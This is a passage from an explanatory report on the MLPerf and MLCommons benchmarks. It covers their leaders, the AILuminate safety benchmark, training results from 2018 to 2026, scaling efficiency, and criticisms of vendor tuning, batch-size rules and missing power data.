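Before the launch, MLPerf already had groups working on phones, very small devices and supercomputers. *MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark* (Janapa Reddi, Kanter and colleagues, 2020) introduced a phone app that measures both speed and accuracy on vision and language tasks. The main makers of mobile chips helped develop it. Phones are hard to compare because each combines different chips and software, and changing the software alone can alter a model's answers. In the earlier inference work, moving one object detector from TensorFlow to TensorFlow's mobile version reduced the detector's precision score from 23.1% to 22.3%.

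MLPerf Tiny covers microcontrollers, the simple chips in sensors and household devices. Microcontrollers were one of Janapa Reddi's research interests. In the interview with Harvard SEAS, he contrasted them with phones, which use about 3 watts, and autonomous cars, whose computers use more than 2,500. Microcontrollers run on thousandths of a watt, so a battery-powered sensor could analyse its own data for long periods.

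MLCommons also has benchmarks at the other end of the range, for scientific supercomputers and for the storage systems that supply data to accelerators. By September 2026, MLCommons' *Better AI for Everyone* also listed benchmarks for cars and personal computers, and AlgoPerf, which compares training algorithms. The supercomputer benchmark was still on the list, but MLCommons no longer listed a working group for it, which suggests work on it had slowed or stopped.

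### AILuminate and the measurement of safety

In 2023 MLCommons set up a working group on AI safety, its largest departure from measuring speed. The group included engineers, academics, standards specialists and civil-society advocates. It announced a trial version of its benchmark in April 2024, according to AIwire's *MLCommons*. In May MLCommons agreed to develop common safety tests with AI Verify, a Singapore organisation.

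The finished benchmark, AILuminate, tests how safely a large language model responds to users. Testers give the model prompts that could draw out harmful answers, then grade its responses. MLCommons released version 1.0 on 4 December 2024, as AIwire reported. A French version followed at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, according to MLCommons (2025). By September 2026 the project had further branches for AI agents, for models that handle images or sound as well as text, and for "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards.

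Safety is harder to define than speed. MLPerf can measure how long a model takes to reach a set accuracy, but people disagree about which answers are harmful and how serious each one is. A safety grade therefore depends more on the judgement of the people who design the test than a speed score does.

Mattson, one of MLPerf's founders, also chaired the safety working group and was re-elected in April 2024. He argued that a common test would make AI safer and reduce "purchasing and compliance uncertainty" by giving buyers and regulators a shared measure. The founders had made much the same argument for MLPerf in 2018. Industry sponsors supported the safety project, financially or otherwise, so it too depended partly on the industry it assessed.

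### The 2024 change and the leaders in 2026

On 26 June 2024 Mattson told members that Rebecca Weiss would become interim executive director and that Kanter, who had been executive director since the early years, would become head of MLPerf. The announcement is in Kanter's *MLCommons Leadership Evolution* (2024), an email thread. Weiss had spent more than ten years at Mozilla, where she built the data-science team, and had worked on MLCommons' safety project for six months.

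Mattson said the change would give every part of a growing organisation enough support. MLCommons said that MLPerf would benefit from Kanter's "dedicated focus". Kanter would report directly to the board, while Weiss concentrated on safety, medical benchmarks and data.

Weiss later became the permanent executive director. The AI Alliance, an association of AI organisations, lists her without the word "interim" on an undated page. The page describes the researcher Yann LeCun as having left Meta, so it dates from late 2025 at the earliest. Kanter was still head of MLPerf in April 2026. MLCommons described Janapa Reddi as vice president in its 2026 announcement of a programme for young researchers.

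It is less certain who is president. Mattson held the post in May 2024, according to Asia Tech x Singapore's *Peter Mattson* (2024), a conference profile. AI Standards Hub's *Peter Mattson* also calls him president, but it is undated and repeats a sentence from the conference profile word for word. It may be an old biography, so it is weak evidence that he was still president in late 2026.

### What the founders did next

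Mattson had the longest continuous role of the six founding leads, first as MLPerf's general chair and then as president of MLCommons and chair of its safety group. He remained a senior staff engineer at Google until at least May 2024. He is also the only one of the six with a clear claim to have founded both MLPerf and MLCommons.

Janapa Reddi and Kanter both helped set up MLCommons, but neither is on the 2018 and 2019 lists of MLPerf's founders. An older MLCommons leadership page describes Kanter as "a Founder" of the consortium. He signed the April 2026 email "Founder, Head of MLPerf", which a reader could easily take to mean that he founded MLPerf. Janapa Reddi was on the first MLCommons board and, by 2026, had risen from associate professor to professor at Harvard.

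The other founders had smaller roles after the first two years. Diamos and Mattson were the only founding leads to co-author the 2019 inference paper. Young, still at Google, helped write the company's post on the launch of MLCommons in December 2020. Wei stayed at Harvard. In 2026 he and David Brooks, who had also worked on Fathom, were supervising a doctoral student there who was in MLCommons' programme for young researchers.

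Patterson, Bailis and Zaharia made their main contributions at the start. They were not on the leadership team in 2020 or among the directors and chairs elected in 2024.

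## What the training results from 2018 to 2026 show

Record training times fell in most rounds, partly because companies entered larger machines. A reader has to look at the number of chips as well as the time to judge how much the hardware or software improved.

### The first two rounds

Google, Intel and NVIDIA entered the first round, v0.5, and MLPerf published their results in December 2018. The second round, v0.6, followed six months later on unchanged hardware. Mattson and colleagues compared the fastest 16-chip entries from each round on five tasks and found that the v0.6 entries were on average 1.3 times as fast.

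New chips and larger systems can't explain that gain, which leaves software and rule changes as possible causes. MLPerf made the test harder by raising the quality target for three of the five tasks, including ResNet-50, whose target rose from 74.9% to 75.9%. But it also made faster times easier to reach, because it stopped counting start-up time and allowed LARS, an optimizer that adjusts the learning rate separately for each layer of a network and works well with large batches. Mattson and colleagues believed that much of the improvement came from general software that vendors also passed on to their users, but they did not measure how much.

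System size grew far more than speed per chip. The fastest entries of any size used 5.5 times as many chips as in the first round, though this figure is the average in the paper's text and the maximum in a caption. LARS probably contributed to this growth too, because larger batches can keep more chips busy. Leaving out start-up time also helped the largest systems most, since their runs were the shortest. A customer with 16 chips would have got the 30% gain but no benefit from the bigger machines.

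Later rounds brought new chips, so the causes of the gains became harder to separate. BINUS University's *AI Training Is Outpacing Moore's Law* (2022), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article, quotes Kanter as saying that the gains had "managed to dramatically outstrip Moore's Law", the trend towards more transistors on each chip. Greater transistor density would explain only a little more than a doubling of performance between the early rounds and June 2021. Software and processor and computer design also improved. In 2023 Kanter gave VentureBeat similar causes, including better compilers and larger systems with faster communication between chips.

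### From ResNet-50 to large language models

MLPerf has replaced every task from its first round. The MLCommons results table shows the final round for six of the seven. Both translation models last appeared in v0.7, Go in v2.1, Mask R-CNN in v3.1 and ResNet-50 in v4.1 (2024). ResNet-50 therefore provides the longest series of comparable results, about six years, although its target rose slightly in that time.

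MLPerf added its first large language model, GPT-3, in v3.0 in 2023. Two years later it replaced GPT-3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. For continuity, MLCommons kept the same measure of quality and the same validation text. It used a sample of only 5,760 sequences so that testing the model would take little time compared with training it. The v5.1 round, in November 2025, added the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and an image generator, FLUX.1. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) reported a record diversity of systems in that round.

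By 2026, five of the seven tasks involved large language models, and the other two were image generation and recommendation. These tasks match what many buyers of large systems now do, but the suite no longer includes speech recognition or finding objects in photographs. A company that trains models for cars or medical scanners has to rely on older results, which don't cover the newest chips.

### The 2026 rounds

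The v6.0 results came out on 16 June 2026. MLCommons (2026) counted 95 systems from 24 organisations, with more than twice as many cloud systems as in the previous round. About 60% of the systems consisted of several linked computers.

Both new tasks used a "mixture of experts" model, in which a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few specialised sub-networks. The rest stay idle, which reduces the computation needed. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. GPT-OSS 20B has 21 billion and uses 3.6 billion.

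Submitters also tried several ways of training with 4-bit numbers, which MLPerf can compare fairly because every entry must still reach the quality target. In MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion*, a collection of submitters' statements, the chip company AMD reported a gain of 3.5 times on one language task since v5.0. AMD had moved both from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers and from its MI300X chip to the newer MI355X, so the figure does not show what either change achieved alone.

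Version 6.1 followed on 16 November. It included the first results for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips, which NVIDIA (2026) compared with its previous generation, the GB300, using the same number of GPUs for each. Vera Rubin was twice as fast on DeepSeek-V3 and 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast on the other six tasks. NVIDIA made these comparisons itself from official results, and the "up to 2x" in its headline refers only to DeepSeek-V3.

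The new task in v6.1 was reinforcement learning on Qwen3.5 397B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It uses GRPO, a method in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The system must therefore generate text as well as learn from it. The Go task had also required a model to produce its own training data, by playing games against itself, but the suite had lacked such a task since v2.1.

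### Training time and training compute

The cloud company CoreWeave entered DeepSeek-V3 at three cluster sizes in v6.0. The training times in its statement to MLCommons match those in its post. Multiplying each training time by the number of GPUs gives the total GPU time.

| GPUs | Time to train | Speed relative to 2,048 GPUs | Total GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 minutes | 1.0 | 189 hours |
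| 4,096 | 3.09 minutes | 1.8 | 211 hours |
| 8,192 | 2.02 minutes | 2.7 | 276 hours |

Using four times as many GPUs made training 2.7 times as fast and increased the total GPU time per run by 46%. CoreWeave called this "near-linear scaling", which overstates the result. The first doubling of the number of GPUs made training 1.8 times as fast, and the second made it a further 1.5 times as fast.

One likely reason is that each batch contains a limited amount of work. The rules require at least 15,360 text sequences per batch. At that minimum, 2,048 GPUs have 7.5 sequences each between updates of the model, while 8,192 GPUs have fewer than two, so the GPUs in the larger cluster spend more of their time exchanging data and waiting for one another. Smaller clusters lose little efficiency as they grow. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports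 that in v6.1, going from 256 to 1,024 Vera Rubin GPUs cut the time from 16 minutes to about four, an efficiency of about 97%.

GPU time differs slightly from training compute, the total amount of calculation, because it also includes time GPUs spend waiting. If CoreWeave used similar batches at all three sizes, its runs needed about the same amount of calculation, and most of the extra 87 hours was lost time. A customer renting by the hour pays for the extra hours whether or not the GPUs were calculating.

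Record times can also mislead readers who compare rounds. The next table uses the fastest times NVIDIA listed after v5.1 and v6.0. The systems used different versions of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

| Task | v5.1 record | GPU time | v6.0 record | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 minutes on 5,120 GPUs | 853 hours | 7.07 minutes on 8,192 GPUs | 965 hours |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.2 minutes on 512 GPUs | 44 hours | 4.46 minutes on 1,024 GPUs | 76 hours |
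| FLUX.1 | 12.5 minutes on 1,152 GPUs | 240 hours | 17.1 minutes on 512 GPUs | 146 hours |

Both Llama records improved, but only because the runs used more GPU time. The best FLUX.1 time was 37% slower because nobody entered as large a system, but that run used 39% less GPU time, so record times alone give a misleading picture of progress in image generation.

A series of record MLPerf times mixes the effects of better hardware with those of more hardware, which matters to researchers who use the results to study trends. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) took its figures for ImageNet training time from the first three MLPerf rounds. These are measured times to a set accuracy, which are hard to find elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* instead used data about individual chips, which avoids the problem of scale. It estimated, for example, that 16-bit calculation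 on specialised circuits is roughly 10 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit calculation. How fast a large cluster trains a model also depends on memory and the links between chips, so Epoch AI studied those too.

### Why a two-minute run is not full training

CoreWeave headlined its post "CoreWeave Trains DeepSeek-V3 in Two Minutes". Another copy of the post has "DeepSeek-V3 Benchmark" in the headline, which is more accurate. The benchmark task does not require training DeepSeek-V3 from scratch, which nobody can do in two minutes.

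The run starts from a model that DeepSeek had already trained and released. MLCommons (2026) says the benchmark covers "only a small slice" of full training. The designers chose a trained starting point because a new mixture-of-experts model at first sends too many tokens to some experts and too few to others. In their tests, this imbalance lasted for about half of the benchmark, though it takes up a much smaller part of a real training run.

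The released model needed one adjustment because the benchmark uses Llama 3's tokenizer instead of DeepSeek's, which upset the balance between experts again. The designers therefore trained the model for another 50 steps and gave the result to all submitters. The experts are now balanced for more than 98% of a run.

Timing stops when the model's loss on validation text falls to 3.6. Loss measures how poorly the model predicts the next token, and a loss of 3.6 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 37 equally likely tokens (e^3.6 ≈ 37). This target is convenient for comparing machines, but customers would not accept the resulting model as a finished product.

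The two-minute figure shows how fast the system runs once training has started. A company could use it to compare clusters for a long run, but would have to allow separately for start-up, hardware failures and the much larger amount of text such a run uses.

### Criticisms and replies

Few organisations can afford the largest entries. CoreWeave was the only submitter in v6.0 to run DeepSeek-V3 on more than 2,048 GB300 GPUs. When MLCommons (2026) introduced the GPT-OSS 20B task, it acknowledged that tasks needing many linked machines "can create a barrier to entry", and it designed the new task to run on a single computer with eight GPUs. The reference version takes about 6.5 hours. Lambda, another cloud company, finished the task in 96 minutes. The rules require ten runs, which at Lambda's speed would take about 129 hours of GPU time, less than CoreWeave used for one DeepSeek-V3 run. Smaller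 organisations can therefore take part, and the University of Florida was among those that entered v6.1, but they still can't compete for the records that vendors advertise.

NVIDIA's chips were the only ones with results on all seven tasks in both 2026 rounds. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports that they also had the fastest time on every task in v6.0. MLCommons pointed to the 13 kinds of accelerator in that round, but submitters' statements mention about ten models from NVIDIA and AMD alone, so the count is a poor measure of how many companies compete.

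A chip may be missing from the results for reasons other than speed. Mattson and colleagues noted in 2019 that some processors suit only certain applications, and a company may also decide that an entry isn't worth its engineers' time. Google entered only DeepSeek-V3 in v6.0, and its statement describes a system with NVIDIA's networking. In v6.1 Google (2026) published ten results, some on its own Ironwood TPUs. AMD has entered several tasks but often trails by a generation. Genkina reported in *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* that AMD's newest chip in the v5.0 round matched NVIDIA's H200, while NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips took the top results. Buyers can fairly compare NVIDIA's systems with rivals' only where rivals enter, because the other results only compare NVIDIA's systems with one another.

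Vendors also choose which results to submit, and they tune their systems for the test. On one rack of GB300 GPUs, the server company HPE cut the training time for Llama 3.1 405B from 475 minutes to 158 by shortening the "warm-up", the early steps in which the learning rate rises. Smaller batches then cut it to 50 minutes. Tuning alone made training 9.5 times faster, a far larger gain than a new generation of chips brings.

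HPE made these changes in the open division. The closed division limits settings to keep such differences from deciding the result. But settings that suit thousands of GPUs can waste time on a single rack, so a closed-division result may make a small system look slower than it would be for a customer who can choose their own settings.

MLPerf has two other defences against special tuning. Software for systems in the "available" category must have version numbers and support for general use, which discourages code that works only for the benchmark. Submitters must also publish what others need to repeat their runs. AMD wrote a step-by-step guide to its v6.0 entries and reported that its partners' times on two language tasks were within 6% of its own. These results show that AMD's times don't depend on one specially prepared machine, but they are weaker evidence than an outsider's test because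 the partners sell AMD hardware and may have had AMD's help.

MLCommons members help write the rules they compete under. AMD, NVIDIA and NIT University led the design of the GPT-OSS 20B benchmark. The reference code uses AMD's software, and the designers tested it mainly on AMD and NVIDIA chips. The two companies are rivals, so each had reason to object to a rule that favoured the other, but neither had the same reason to protect another company with a very different chip.

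The minimum batch size for DeepSeek-V3 is an example of a technical choice that can affect competitors differently. MLCommons found that the model ran efficiently with batches of 512 to about 2,000 sequences, but set the minimum at 15,360. It explained that DeepSeek's own training had reached that size, and that the rule would prevent "hero runs" with tiny batches that nobody would use in production. These are good reasons, but the rule also favors owners of large clusters, because small batches can't keep thousands of GPUs busy. MLCommons publishes its reasons for such choices, so outsiders can question them. When it announced the v6.0 results, it also invited submitters and other stakeholders to join the working group that writes the training rules.

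Cost and power are the largest gaps in the results. In the first two rounds, submitters could report a "cloud scale" figure, calculated from a system's processors, memory and accelerators. Mattson and colleagues found that it closely tracked rental prices at three cloud providers. Power measurement is also optional. *MLPerf Power* (2024), a paper on the method, counted 1,841 power results across MLPerf's suites, and only 12 were for training.

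The energy used in training is harder to measure because a large cluster can't have a power meter on every computer. Submitters use the cluster's own sensors and may estimate the power of network switches. The method adds up the energy that the computers and network use during the run, but leaves out cooling and separate storage. Buyers could compare most of the energy used by two systems if submitters reported this total.

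The benchmarking company KRAI gave one example in v6.0 of why this information matters. It found that NVIDIA's GH200 took 30% to 35% longer than the same number of H200s to fine-tune a language model. But each GH200 drew about 510 watts, compared with about 700 for each H200, so by these figures the GH200s used 2% to 5% less energy for the same job.
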